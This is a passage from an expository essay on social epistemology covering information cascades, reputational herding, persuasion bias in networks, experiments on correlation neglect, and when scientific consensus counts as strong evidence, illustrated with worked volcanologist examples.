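Lackey and Barnett agree on the cases people are most likely to meet. They disagree about cases where every source of variation between the two people is either absent or already known to the observer, and there the calculation supports Barnett. But Lackey makes a good practical point that experts who rely on one another or on the same evidence nearly always have some chance of noticing a mistake, so counting them as exactly one opinion is usually wrong. Counting them as much more than one can be just as wrong, since the extra factor may be 1.04.

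### Whether copying itself matters

The main remaining dispute is whether it matters who influenced whom, once the listener has worked out how likely each person was to agree. Barnett thinks it doesn't, and that copying is just the most obvious reason to expect agreement. The people who use the same rule count as one believer even though they never influenced one another. A critical student can add evidence by agreeing with his teacher, even if he learned everything from him.

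This makes dependence relative to what the observer knows. If one onlooker sees Chad copy from Beth and another doesn't, Chad's answer is completely dependent for the first and may be partly independent for the second. The second onlooker may reasonably give his answer some weight, but she is still mistaken about how much information the two answers contain. To find out how much evidence a crowd actually has, an observer has to ask how its members came to their views.

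Influence can also change how accurate people's opinions are. Finnur Dellsén claimed in 2020 to have proved that a consensus is more reliable if the experts are more autonomous, meaning that they don't accept a claim simply because other experts do. Wright argues in *The Value of Independence between Experts* (2024) that the proof fails because it assumes that a more autonomous group and a less autonomous one are equally likely to agree on a claim when it is true. Since the less autonomous group agrees more often overall, all its extra agreement must then be on false claims. If instead the groups are equally likely to agree on a false claim, the less autonomous group's consensus is more reliable.

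Suppose two experts work apart, and each independently accepts a claim 70 percent of the time if it is true and 30 percent if it is false. If both accept it, the odds that it is true are multiplied by about 5.4. If they exchange reasons, each might accept a true claim 80 percent of the time and a false one 20 percent, and both might accept a true claim 75 percent of the time and a false one 5 percent. They then jointly accept a true claim more often than before, and their agreement multiplies the odds by 15. Wright argues that the value of autonomy lies in letting a group use its members' different skills to criticise a claim, so ten identical experts who decide autonomously are like one expert who checks the same evidence ten times.

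Philosophers also disagree about what to assume when nobody knows how a crowd formed its opinions. In a comment that Goldman reports, John Pollock suggested treating experts as independent until there is evidence to the contrary. Goldman replied that even experts who never influence each other have often learned from the same third person, and that novices can know this.

The choice of assumption matters a great deal. Suppose a leader and ten other people, all of competence 0.7, unanimously accept a claim. If the listener follows Pollock, she multiplies the odds by 11,000. If she thinks it equally likely that the ten are blind copiers or that they all judged independently, she should multiply the odds by only 2.4, because copiers are certain to be unanimous, while ten independent people would all be right less than 3 percent of the time. If seven of the ten agree with the leader and three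 dissent, the same listener can rule out blind copying. The vote of eight to three then multiplies her odds by 69, far more than the unanimous vote does.

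## How people who speak in turn come to copy each other

People who reason perfectly well and try only to be right can still end up copying each other blindly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) and *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) present economic models of how this happens. In both models, people choose one after another, and each chooses only once. Each person sees what earlier people chose but not the evidence behind their choices. She weighs those choices together with any private evidence she has and picks the option most likely to be right. An *information cascade* begins when the earlier choices outweigh any private evidence the next person could have, so that she copies her predecessors whatever her own evidence is.

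### The first four speakers

Suppose volcanologists tell a town meeting, one at a time, whether the volcano will erupt this year. Before anyone takes a reading, an eruption is as likely as not. Each volcanologist has her own instrument, which is right with probability 0.7, and the instruments err independently. She hears the earlier answers but doesn't see the readings behind them. If her evidence is evenly balanced, she tosses a coin to choose her answer, as in the simplest version of the model by Bikhchandani and colleagues.

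The first volcanologist simply reports what her instrument shows. Suppose she says yes.

The second person now knows the first person's reading. If his own instrument also points to an eruption, he says yes. If it points to a quiet year, the two readings cancel and he tosses a coin.

Suppose the second volcanologist says yes too. The third knows that the first yes came from an instrument and that the second may have come from a coin flip. The first two both say yes with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 if an eruption is coming, and with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195 if it isn't. Together, their answers multiply the odds of an eruption by about 3.05, compared with 2.33 for a single reading. If the third volcanologist's instrument indicates an eruption, she says yes. If it indicates a quiet year, the odds of an eruption are still 1.31 to 1, a credence of 0.57, so she says yes anyway.

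The fourth hears three yeses, but he knows that the third volcanologist would have said yes whatever her instrument showed. Her answer gives him no new information, so he faces the same odds she did and also says yes. So does everyone after him. In Goldman's terms they are all non-discriminating reflectors, although none of them is a slavish follower or has made a mistake.

If the first two speakers disagree, everybody can infer that their readings were opposite, so the third and fourth speakers are in the same position as the first and second were. The meeting continues this way until one answer leads by two, and from then on everyone copies it. This seldom takes long. The probability that no cascade has begun after an even number *n* of speakers is [*p*(1 − *p*)]^(*n*/2), where *p* is the competence of each instrument. For *p* = 0.7, that is 21 percent after two speakers, 4 percent after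 four and 0.04 percent after ten.

### How much evidence a cascade contains

Each pair of speakers starts a correct cascade with probability *p*(*p* + 1)/2 and a wrong one with probability (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2. Otherwise the next pair starts afresh. The probability that the eventual cascade is correct is the first of these divided by their sum:

chance that the cascade is right = *p*(*p* + 1) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]

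The length of the line doesn't appear in the formula. The table compares a cascade with people of the same competence who vote without hearing one another.

| Competence | Cascade of any length | Majority of 3 independent voters | Majority of 1,001 independent voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.65 | above 0.999 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.78 | above 0.999 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.90 | above 0.999 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.97 | above 0.999 |

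At a competence of 0.7, a townswoman who has heard a thousand volcanologists agree in turn should have a credence of only 0.75 that they are right. Two independent opinions would justify 0.84. The thousand are weaker evidence because the second speaker may have tossed a coin, and everyone after the second would have agreed whatever their own instruments showed. If undecided speakers always went by their own instruments instead of tossing a coin, the cascade would be worth exactly two independent opinions.

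As with blind copiers, the unanimity gives the cascade away, because a thousand independent volcanologists would hardly ever all agree.

A cascade can also go against nearly all the evidence people hold. In an example from Banerjee, 100 people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone knows that, before any tips, restaurant A has a 51 percent chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, and all tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A arrives first and goes in. The second person's tip cancels the first, so she falls back on the 51 percent and also chooses A. She would have chosen A with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and does the same. All 100 eat at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better. The second person's choice is sensible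 given what she knows, but it harms everyone behind her by hiding her tip. If she had followed that tip, the third person would have known of two tips for B and one for A, and everyone from then on would have gone to B.

In Banerjee's formal model, people choose from a range of options, only one of which is right, and some people have no tip. If half of the people have a tip and half of the tips are right, his formula gives a one in three chance that nobody ever finds the right option, however many people choose. If they couldn't see each other's choices, somebody in a large enough population would almost certainly find it.

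The order of speaking matters a great deal, and so can tiny differences in skill. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that if the first speaker is slightly better than the rest, the second does best to copy her, so the others add nothing. If her competence is 0.71 and everyone else's is 0.70, the whole line is right 71 percent of the time. If hers is 0.69, the second speaker relies on his own evidence, the third learns from both, and the line ends up right about 80 percent of the time.

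### What breaks a cascade

Some crowds conform because they punish dissenters, or because people benefit from using the same technology as their neighbours. Such conformity gets harder to shift as more people join. Bikhchandani and colleagues stress that a cascade doesn't get harder to shift, because the people who join it add no evidence. The thousandth volcanologist faces the same odds of 3.05 to 1 as the third. If somebody publishes a reading from another instrument, no better than the others, and it points to a quiet year, the odds fall to 1.31 to 1. The next speaker's own reading then decides her answer again, so answers start to reveal new evidence.

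Even a few public readings make a correct cascade more likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues find that, with a competence of 0.75 and no public evidence, the crowd is in the correct cascade 81 percent of the time when the thousandth person chooses. This rises to 86 percent if one public reading appears per thousand people on average, and to 98 percent if ten do. But a weak public report released before anyone has spoken can leave some people worse off, because it can make the first speaker's answer less informative about her own evidence.

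They offer the spread of hybrid corn as a possible real case. In one New Mexico village, the share of growers who planted it rose from nothing in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947, since it yielded three times as much as the old seed. Two years later only 3 percent still planted it, because the villagers had decided it tasted worse. The model predicts this kind of sudden reversal, but we would also expect it if each grower had tried the corn and disliked it.

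The problem disappears if speakers share their evidence. If every volcanologist showed her reading along with her answer, later speakers could use all the readings, including those that went against the answers given. A long enough run of contrary readings would then overturn a wrong majority. If speakers don't share their readings, they can give their credences instead of a bare yes or no. The third volcanologist says yes whatever her instrument shows, but her credence is 0.57 if it points to a quiet year and 0.88 if it points to an eruption, so anyone who hears the number can work out what she saw. Banerjee makes the same point with a model in which each person announces a best estimate of an unknown quantity. The estimates converge on the truth because others can work out from each one everything that person knows. He adds that many real choices are too coarse to reveal this much, such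 as when machines come in only a few sizes.

A speaker with much better evidence can also end the run of copying. In the volcano case, any expert who is right more than about 75 percent of the time should go by her own instrument, however many people have spoken. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen proved in 2000 that if there is no limit to how strong a person's private evidence might be, a crowd cannot settle permanently on the wrong answer, because sooner or later someone will have evidence strong enough to overturn it. If there is a limit, a wrong answer can last forever. An expert with strong evidence is therefore more useful speaking late than speaking first. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that the least expert people should ideally speak first, though they find it hard to see how such an order would come about by itself.

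### Cascades in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published the first laboratory test in 1997. Six players took turns guessing which of two urns the experimenters were using. One urn held two balls of one kind and one of another, and the other held the reverse. Each player privately saw one ball, which pointed to the right urn two times in three, and then guessed aloud. The experimenters paid for correct guesses. In their main design, cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier guesses gave a later player reason to ignore her own ball.

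Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment and also ran a version that rewarded players for conforming to others, as some real proceedings do. They saw substantial cascades in that version too.

However, players are less willing to copy than the theory requires. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker 2010) pooled 13 experiments to find out when players would do better to go against their own signal, given how the others actually behaved. In those situations, most players still followed their own signal. The average player went against it only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although any odds above 1 to 1 should have been enough.

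Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found that Weizsäcker's method exaggerated players' reluctance to follow others. Weizsäcker had estimated how reliable the signals were from the rounds that players happened to play, although the experimenters had told the players the true figure. A signal that is right two times in three may be right only half the time over a dozen rounds, and players who trusted it would then be counted as mistaken. With the true figures, and 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people in a slightly different set of 13 experiments, players followed others 60 percent of the time when it paid, instead of 44 percent. When it paid to follow their own signal, they did so 92 percent of the time. On average they abandoned their own signal when the odds against it were about 1.6 to 1. They still earned 87 percent of what the best choices would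 have earned them. The same researchers also ran a single experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, in which the bias nearly vanished.

Stubbornness of this kind makes a crowd more informative than the pure model implies. If a volcanologist goes along with the crowd against her own instrument only 60 percent of the time, her yes multiplies the odds by about 1.22, and ten such yeses in a row multiply them by about 7. A long unanimous run from such people would be good evidence, because someone would soon dissent if the crowd were wrong. But people also copy more readily as the case for copying gets stronger, so later yeses in a long run are probably weaker evidence than earlier ones.

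### Copying to protect a reputation

The people in these models want only to be right. In 1990 David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein had already described managers who care what their employers think of their ability. In their model, some managers have real insight and the rest have only noise, and nobody, including the managers, knows which are which. Managers with insight tend to see the same thing because they are looking at something real, so agreeing with others makes a manager look able.

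A small example shows how strong this motive can be. Two advisers each have an even chance of being skilled. Skilled advisers all get the same reading, which is right 80 percent of the time, and an unskilled adviser's reading is a coin toss. The employer hears both forecasts, later learns what happened, and assumes that each adviser honestly reported his own reading. The table gives the employer's probability that the second adviser is skilled.

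| | First adviser was right | First adviser was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Second adviser was right | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Second adviser was wrong | 0.13 | 0.46 |

An adviser loses very little reputation if he and the other adviser are both wrong, but nearly all of it if he is wrong alone. Being right alone also leaves him with a lower reputation than being right together. If the second adviser's reading contradicts the forecast he has just heard, the two readings cancel, and he thinks each outcome equally likely. He can expect a reputation of 0.56 if he repeats the first forecast and 0.33 if he reports his own reading. So he repeats the forecast, and an employer who understands his position learns nothing from him.

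Banerjee notes that a reputational herd can form with only two people, whereas in his own model two people always do as well as they can. He regards the two explanations as compatible, but thinks the reputational one fits asset markets better than decisions such as how many children to have, where people aren't trying to impress an employer.

Rewards can also discourage copying. In academic research, for instance, most of the credit goes to whoever is first. Banerjee shows that a bonus for the first person to choose the right option makes people follow their own evidence for longer. But unless the bonus is very large, the crowd behind some option eventually becomes so convincing that people with their own evidence give up their chance at the bonus and join it.

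### Experts who speak in sequence

Stock analysts are the best-studied experts of this kind, because they publish dated recommendations on the same companies and anyone can check the results. Ivo Welch, who had worked on the 1992 cascade model, reported in 2000 that an analyst's buy or sell recommendation influences the next two analysts who cover the stock. The prevailing consensus also influenced analysts, but no more strongly when it better predicted later returns, which suggests that they were following it without much information.

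Career concerns seem to be part of the reason. Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon found, also in 2000, that inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus than experienced ones, and were more likely to lose their jobs over forecasts far from it, even when the forecasts were equally accurate. But when Dan Bernhardt and two colleagues tested analysts' earnings forecasts in 2006, they found the reverse of herding, with analysts pushing their forecasts further from the consensus than their own information justified. So experts who can see each other's opinions don't always lean towards them.

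Committees provide some evidence that concern for reputation affects what people say. In 1993 the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee agreed to publish transcripts of its meetings. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members afterwards voiced less disagreement with the chairman's proposals in discussion. Publishing the reasons behind opinions can counter cascades, but here the prospect of publication seems to have made members less willing to give their reasons.

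*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) collects cases from other fields. In a controlled experiment, traders from the Chicago Board of Trade went against their own private information to follow others' incorrect choices. Patients waiting for a transplant turn down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue did. Employers treat a gap in an applicant's career as a sign that other employers have rejected her.

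The kidney case closely resembles the model, because each patient sees that earlier patients refused but not why. An earlier patient may have refused because the kidney was the wrong size for him. But a series of refusals in such records can also come from several doctors who each notice the same defect. Experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter knows what each person saw.

### Silent first judgments

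The most direct remedy, which both 1992 papers consider, is to collect some opinions before anyone has heard the others. Banerjee proposes that the first *n* people choose without seeing anyone else's choice, and that everyone after them sees all the earlier choices. If eleven volcanologists of competence 0.7 write down their answers before the meeting starts, their majority is right 92 percent of the time, and a twelfth who hears the tally will do at least as well, compared with 75 percent for a meeting in which everybody speaks in turn. Each of the eleven gives up at most about five percentage points of accuracy, and nothing if they may revise their answers after seeing the tally.

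Having advisers write down their answers before any discussion also protects against reputational herding, since they can't repeat a forecast they haven't heard. They may still guess what the others will write, so the protection is weaker where everyone already knows the fashionable view. Writing answers first doesn't prevent errors with a common cause, such as a faulty seismograph that all the advisers rely on.

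## How repeated claims get counted twice in networks

In a cascade, each person speaks once and draws the right conclusions from what earlier speakers said. But members of a profession talk to one another for years, and a claim that one of them made may come back to her months later from somebody who got it from her. In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) call the failure to allow for such repetition *persuasion bias*. A person with this bias treats a repeated claim as new evidence because she doesn't see that it came from a source she has already counted.

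Their model builds on one that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Each person in a network starts with an estimate of some quantity. In every round, she hears the current estimates of the people she listens to and replaces her own with a weighted average of theirs and hers. Her weights never change. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, explain that Bayes's rule recommends the first round of averaging if the errors are independent and normally distributed and the weights match people's accuracy. Averaging the same way in later rounds is a mistake, because the estimates people hear by then already incorporate one another, so the same information is counted again.

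### Three volcanologists

Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara each estimate how high a volcano's ash cloud will rise. They are equally accurate and their errors are independent. Anna hears Ben and Clara, but they hear only her. Everyone gives equal weight to each estimate they have, including their own, so Anna gives each a weight of one third, while Ben and Clara each give half to Anna's and half to their own. Their initial estimates are 17, 10 and 3 kilometres. The best way to combine three equally good estimates is the plain average, which is 10 kilometres.

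| Round | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | 13.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 11.17 | 11.75 | 10 |
| 3 | 10.97 | 11.46 | 10.58 |
| 4 | 11.00 | 11.22 | 10.78 |
| Long run | 11 | 11 | 11 |

Anna has the best answer after one round, 10, but moves away from it in the next. Her original 17 has half the weight in both Ben's 13.5 and Clara's 10, and a third of the weight in her own 10. When she averages the three figures, she counts her first estimate three times, so it gets a weight of 4/9 in her new estimate when it should get 1/3.

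Her weight doesn't keep growing, because Ben's and Clara's first estimates also come back to them through her. To find where it settles, note that a person's final influence is the sum, over everybody who listens to her (herself included), of the listener's influence times the weight the listener gives her. For Anna and Ben this means

Anna's influence = 1/3 × Anna's + 1/2 × Ben's + 1/2 × Clara's

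Ben's influence = 1/3 × Anna's + 1/2 × Ben's

The second equation makes Ben's influence two thirds of Anna's, and Clara's equation has the same form, so her influence equals Ben's. The three must add up to 1, so Anna has 3/7, Ben and Clara have 2/7 each, and the group settles on (3 × 17 + 2 × 10 + 2 × 3)/7 = 11 kilometres. DeMarzo and his co-authors call a person's effect on the group's opinion her *social influence*. It depends on how well connected she is as well as on how accurate she is. Where listening is mutual and everyone weights what they hear equally, influence is proportional to the number of estimates each person averages, which is three for Anna and two for each of the others.

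Anna, Ben and Clara could have avoided the error if they had understood the network. When Ben hears Anna say 10 in the second round, he can work out that this is the average of her 17, his own 10 and a third number, which must be 3. He and Clara would then adopt her figure, and the discussion would end. To do this, he needs to know whom Anna listens to and how she combines what she hears. Golub and Jackson remark that in complicated networks the correct calculation can be difficult even for a modeller who knows every link.

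The loss in the example is small, since the consensus is as accurate as the average of 2.9 independent estimates instead of 3, but it grows with the size of the network. If Anna hears a thousand people who each hear only her, her influence is 1,001/3,001, or about a third. The consensus of all 1,001 is then as accurate as the average of about nine independent estimates, and that number stays below nine however many people join. An outsider who polled them at the end would find a thousand people in perfect agreement, although their errors were initially independent and nobody meant to defer to Anna.

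Double-counting doesn't harm the average if it affects everyone equally. If Ben and Clara also heard each other, the three would agree on 10 after one round and stay there. If a thousand people stood in a circle and each listened to two neighbours, claims would circulate repeatedly, but each person's starting estimate would still end up with a weight of one thousandth. Such exact balance is rare. Golub and Jackson report that DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel proved that a group of fixed size makes the best use of its information only if its weights satisfy a "knife-edge restriction".

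### Why disagreement lines up

People in most networks discuss more than one question. Suppose the three volcanologists also estimate how long the eruption will last. Anna starts at 4 days, Ben at 20 and Clara at 16. Anna gave the highest figure for the ash cloud and gives the lowest for the duration, so knowing someone's initial position on one question would not help much in predicting their position on the other. After four rounds, Anna is at 11.99 days, Ben at 12.13 and Clara at 11.88. Ben is now highest on both questions, Clara is lowest on both, and Anna is in between.

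This happens because some disagreements fade faster than others. Ben and Clara each move halfway towards the same number, so the gap between them halves each round. The gap between Anna and the midpoint of the other two shrinks to a sixth each round, because they hear her directly and she hears them. After four rounds, a sixteenth of the first gap remains but only about a thousandth of the second. Whatever the question, nearly all the remaining disagreement is between Ben and Clara.

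The same happens in a larger network, where the disagreement that fades slowest is usually between groups that seldom listen to each other. Once the other disagreements have faded, a person's position on the remaining one predicts her opinion on every subject, including logically unrelated ones. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel describe the result as a single left-right spectrum. A split on one question may then mostly reflect who talks to whom, and counting opinions on two questions may measure the same split twice.

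The model explains the pattern of disagreement better than it explains why disagreement lasts. If everyone can reach everyone else through some chain of listeners, and nothing makes opinions oscillate, the averaging ends in consensus. Della Lena, Merlino and Zenou (2026), in *Affective Polarization, Media Outlets, and Opinion Dynamics*, change the rule so that people conform to their own group and reject the other group's views, while also listening to a media outlet that may be biased. They identify conditions under which the two groups keep disagreeing or fail to learn the truth.

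### When a large crowd is still wise

Golub and Jackson ask when naive averaging nevertheless leads a very large network to the truth. They assume that each person starts with an independent estimate that is right on average. They call a growing society *wise* if everyone's final estimate converges to the truth as the society grows, and they prove that this happens if and only if the most influential person's influence shrinks to zero.

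The consensus is a weighted average of the starting estimates, so its error is the same weighted average of the starting errors. If one person keeps a third of the weight, a third of her error stays in the consensus however many others there are. If everybody's weight shrinks towards zero, the errors cancel. The effective number of opinions in a crowd is at least 1/*s* and at most 1/*s*², where *s* is the influence of its most influential member. Anna's influence is about a third, so her thousand colleagues are worth between three and nine independent estimates, and the actual number is close to nine.

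In a network with mutual listening and equal weights, the only obstacle to wisdom is a person whose links remain a sizeable share of all the links in the network. Other networks can go wrong in less visible ways. A small group to which everybody pays some attention, directly or through others, is enough to prevent wisdom if that attention doesn't shrink as the society grows. Suppose everyone gives a share *a* of their weight to the same commentator, and the commentator gives a share *b* of his weight to other people. His influence is then

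influence = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If everyone in a country gives one person a tenth of their weight and he divides a tenth of his among them, he ends up with half the influence, whatever the country's population. If he listens to nobody else, the whole country ends up with his opinion. Golub and Jackson list this imbalance, in which a group gets far more attention than it gives, as one of two patterns that can prevent wisdom. The other is a lack of dispersion, in which small groups pay too little attention to everyone else.

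People may not notice how much weight they have given someone. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2000) suggest in *A Model of Persuasion* that people act as though those they listen to were a representative sample of everyone with valuable information, which may not be true.

Golub and Jackson also show that how quickly a network reaches consensus is unrelated to its wisdom, so quick agreement isn't a sign of accuracy. Their theorem assumes that starting errors are independent, so even a perfectly balanced network doesn't protect against a shared cause of error such as the faulty seismograph.

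The theorem also assumes that everyone starts with an estimate. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) examines networks in which some people have none and adopt one from others. An opinion's weight is then roughly proportional to the share of the network that gets it as a first opinion. If three people in a hundred have evidence and sixty equally well-connected people get their first opinion from one of them, that person's evidence has about 60 percent of the weight, and the other two share the rest. The paper finds that networks that would use everyone's information in the standard model may use only a fraction of it.

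### Do people count repeated information twice?

Golub and Jackson mention experiments by Syngjoo Choi, Douglas Gale and Shachar Kariv on three-person networks. Participants updated fairly well in some circumstances, but were worse at evaluating repeated observations and information of uncertain origin. Such experiments can't easily show whether people forget to correct for repetition or misjudge how the others reason.

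Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, removed that doubt by using computers as the sources. Participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, guessed how many items an imaginary container held and earned more for more accurate guesses. Four equally reliable, independent computers each produced an estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other group saw the first computer's estimate and three averages, each combining that estimate with one of the other three.

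In one task the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best guess was their average, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, because each of the last three estimates had been averaged with the first. A participant could recover the original estimates by doubling each number and subtracting 12, which turns 10.5 back into 9. If she averaged the four numbers she saw instead, she got 9.88 and gave the first computer's estimate five eighths of the weight. This shortcut is right on average over many tasks, but the guesses depend too much on the first computer, so it is only as accurate as averaging 2.3 independent estimates instead of four.

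The median guess was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. They differed significantly in the predicted direction in nine of the ten tasks. In the basic version, the second group earned about €2.70 less, nearly half of what participants typically earned for accuracy. Before starting, everyone had to pass a test that included calculating such reports, so they knew how the computers produced the numbers. Tripling the payments made people spend longer on the problem but didn't reduce the error.

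Most participants either corrected for the repetition almost completely or ignored it almost completely, so the averages describe few of them well. Those with better school grades and scores on a reasoning test were more likely to correct for it. The size of the bias also depends on the setting. On a scale where 0 means full correction and 1 means none, the median was 0.68 in the basic version. In their online appendix, Enke and Zimmermann report medians of 0.39 and 0.24 for two other versions with the same kind of repetition. In the second of these, participants could read the instructions at their own pace.

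The median fell to zero when there were only two computers and one averaged report. It rose again to 0.25 when participants saw three reports based on the same two computers, even though the arithmetic was no harder. When the same participants worked with both repeated and unrepeated information, the vast majority answered correctly. Most people could do the sums, then, but many didn't notice that they needed to subtract anything. In a market experiment with the same kind of information, repeated news also distorted prices, and traders learned little from seeing their profits and losses after each period.

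Repetition is harder to account for when its extent is unknown. Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado (2024), in *Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence*, gave 80 people two cases, one about a possible tumour and one about a criminal suspect. The starting probability that the patient was ill or the suspect guilty was 10 percent. Two investigators then reported, one after the other, that the answer was yes. One was a senior who was right 95 percent of the time, and the other was a novice who was right 80 percent of the time. In one case the second investigator had read the first one's report, and in the other he knew nothing of it.

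If the two reports are independent, the probability should rise to 89 percent. If the second investigator copied the first, it should be 68 percent when the senior reported first and 31 percent when the novice did. Participants gave 87 percent on average in the independent case and 84 percent in the dependent one, a difference that was not statistically significant. When Strittmatter and colleagues asked how much the second report depended on the first, participants rated the dependence at 46 out of 100 in the dependent case and 11 in the independent one. They noticed the dependence but hardly adjusted for it, although those who rated it higher revised their estimates somewhat less after hearing the second report.

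Strittmatter and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Pilditch and three others asked people about two investigators of a plane crash, which was equally likely to be sabotage or an accident. People gave more weight to agreeing reports that were independent when the investigators were equally reliable, but made far less use of the information about dependence when reliability differed. The difference in reliability may have distracted them. Participants also had to guess how far the second investigator relied on the first, so no single figure would have been correct for everyone in the dependent case.

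Strittmatter and colleagues also report two studies by Yousif, Aboody and Keil. In 2018 they found that people seemed not to mind whether the sources behind a consensus had reached it independently. In 2019 they found that people relied too much on a dependent consensus even when they clearly knew it deserved less weight. By contrast, *Belief revision in a micro-social network*, by Fränken and three colleagues (2020), found that people gave more weight to independent sources than to dependent ones when weighing reports from members of a small network about a political question. Participants also treated other people's reports as much weaker evidence than what they had seen for themselves, which would limit the harm that repetition can do.

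These results are consistent if people can recognise dependence when the setting makes it plain, but seldom look for it or work out how much it weakens the evidence. A reader of ten newspaper articles is in a worse position than Enke and Zimmermann's students, because nobody tells her which articles rely on the same press agency.

### Does discussion spoil a crowd's estimate?

In laboratory experiments, averaging can make people's answers more or less accurate. In a much-cited 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and three colleagues, 144 people gave numerical answers to factual questions, answering each one five times. Between attempts, some saw the average of the others' answers, some saw all the answers, and a control group saw nothing. The answers of those who saw this information converged, but the group's collective error didn't improve. The truth more often lay near the edge of the narrower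 range or outside it, so the range became a worse guide for an outsider. People also grew more confident as their answers converged, without becoming more accurate.

In 2017, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola compared networks in which everyone had the same number of contacts with networks in which one person sat at the centre. In the balanced networks, exchanging estimates made the group's average reliably more accurate, even though individual answers became more alike. In the centralised networks, the group moved towards the central person's estimate, and its error was more likely to grow.

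Simple averaging with equal weights can't explain the improvement, because a balanced network leaves the group's average where it started. Becker and his colleagues found that people whose first answers were more accurate revised them less. In the averaging model, a person who moves less has more influence. Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara all hear one another. Anna gives her own estimate 80 percent of the weight, the others give theirs 40 percent, and each splits the rest equally between the other two. Anna's influence is then 0.6 and the others have 0.2 each. If the variance of her errors is a third of theirs, these are the best possible weights, and the variance of the group's estimate is almost a quarter lower than that of a plain average. If she is stubborn but no more accurate than the others, the group's variance is about a third higher than that of a plain average.

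Whether discussion makes a group's estimates more accurate depends on whether the people who change their estimates least know more than the others. If people learn how accurate their earlier answers were, the confident ones may well be better informed. Without that feedback, as with forecasts of events that have never happened, confidence may come from temperament or status instead. An outsider should ideally have both the first estimates and the later ones, because the later average may be more accurate if the network is balanced, but the spread of the first estimates is a better guide to the group's uncertainty.

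## When a scientific consensus is strong evidence

Outsiders seldom see the judgments researchers first made independently. They usually encounter a field after years of discussion, when most of its members already agree. Philosophers of science therefore ask both how many researchers agree and what best explains their agreement.

Dellsén, in *Disagreement and Consensus in Science*, notes that a theory accepted by 51 of 100 experts has a majority but no consensus. Agreement among all 100 is unanimity. He doubts that any single percentage marks where consensus begins. The philosopher Peter Vickers proposes a threshold of 95 percent of a large, international and diverse scientific community. Miller, in *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2024), adds that scientists should never aim for such a figure, because they might reach it by coercing or silencing colleagues.

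Researchers can also agree on a public position they don't all believe. In 1956 leading geneticists wrote a report on atomic radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences and hid their disagreements about safe doses. They feared physicists would otherwise claim authority over radiation safety, and thought the public would cope badly with uncertainty. Counting the geneticists who backed the report would not have shown how many of them believed everything in it.

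### Knowledge as the best explanation

Tucker (2003), in *The epistemic significance of consensus*, asks what best explains a consensus. Researchers may agree because they know the answer, or because they share an interest, a prejudice or a fear. If knowledge is the best explanation, the consensus is a good but fallible sign of knowledge. Tucker argues that this is likely when a consensus is uncoerced, large and "uniquely heterogeneous", meaning that its members share nothing except knowledge that could explain why they agree.

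Suppose a field has four groups of researchers, and each accepts a true claim with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.3. When all four accept a claim, the odds that it is true are multiplied by 81 if the groups have different biases and err independently, but by only 3 if they share one bias and always err together.

*How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus* (Godfrey, 2025) quotes examples from a later book by Tucker. Secular people and believers of many faiths accept Darwinian evolution, whereas creationists are almost all American Protestants who read the Bible literally, so a shared bias explains the creationists' agreement well. Four scientists who agree may be a professor, her assistant, a former student and a junior colleague who needs her vote for tenure. Tucker thinks agreement among hundreds of people in different places, institutions and professions is usually enough.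 If only a handful of experts understand a topic, he says, an outsider has to follow their reasoning, because their agreement alone proves little.

Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, objects that different biases can push people towards the same mistake. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. An eminent researcher had apparently refuted the rival theory that bacteria were responsible, and physiologists believed that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Drug companies had little reason to promote a single course of antibiotics over antacids that patients took for years. These influences were independent, but all favoured the acid theory. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacterium and cured himself with antibiotics to make the case for the bacterial theory, and he and Robin Warren later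 won a Nobel Prize.

If there is even a 10 percent chance that outside pressures would make all four groups accept the claim whether or not it is true, their agreement multiplies the odds by about 6 instead of 81.

### Three conditions, tested on two diseases

Miller proposes examining the evidence as well as the people. He considers a consensus likely to rest on knowledge if it meets three conditions: varied lines of evidence seem to support the same conclusion, the researchers share standards of evidence and basic concepts, and they are socially diverse. Each condition can be met to varying degrees. The agreement that HIV causes AIDS, which is correct, and the agreement about ulcers, which was wrong, are useful cases for testing these conditions.

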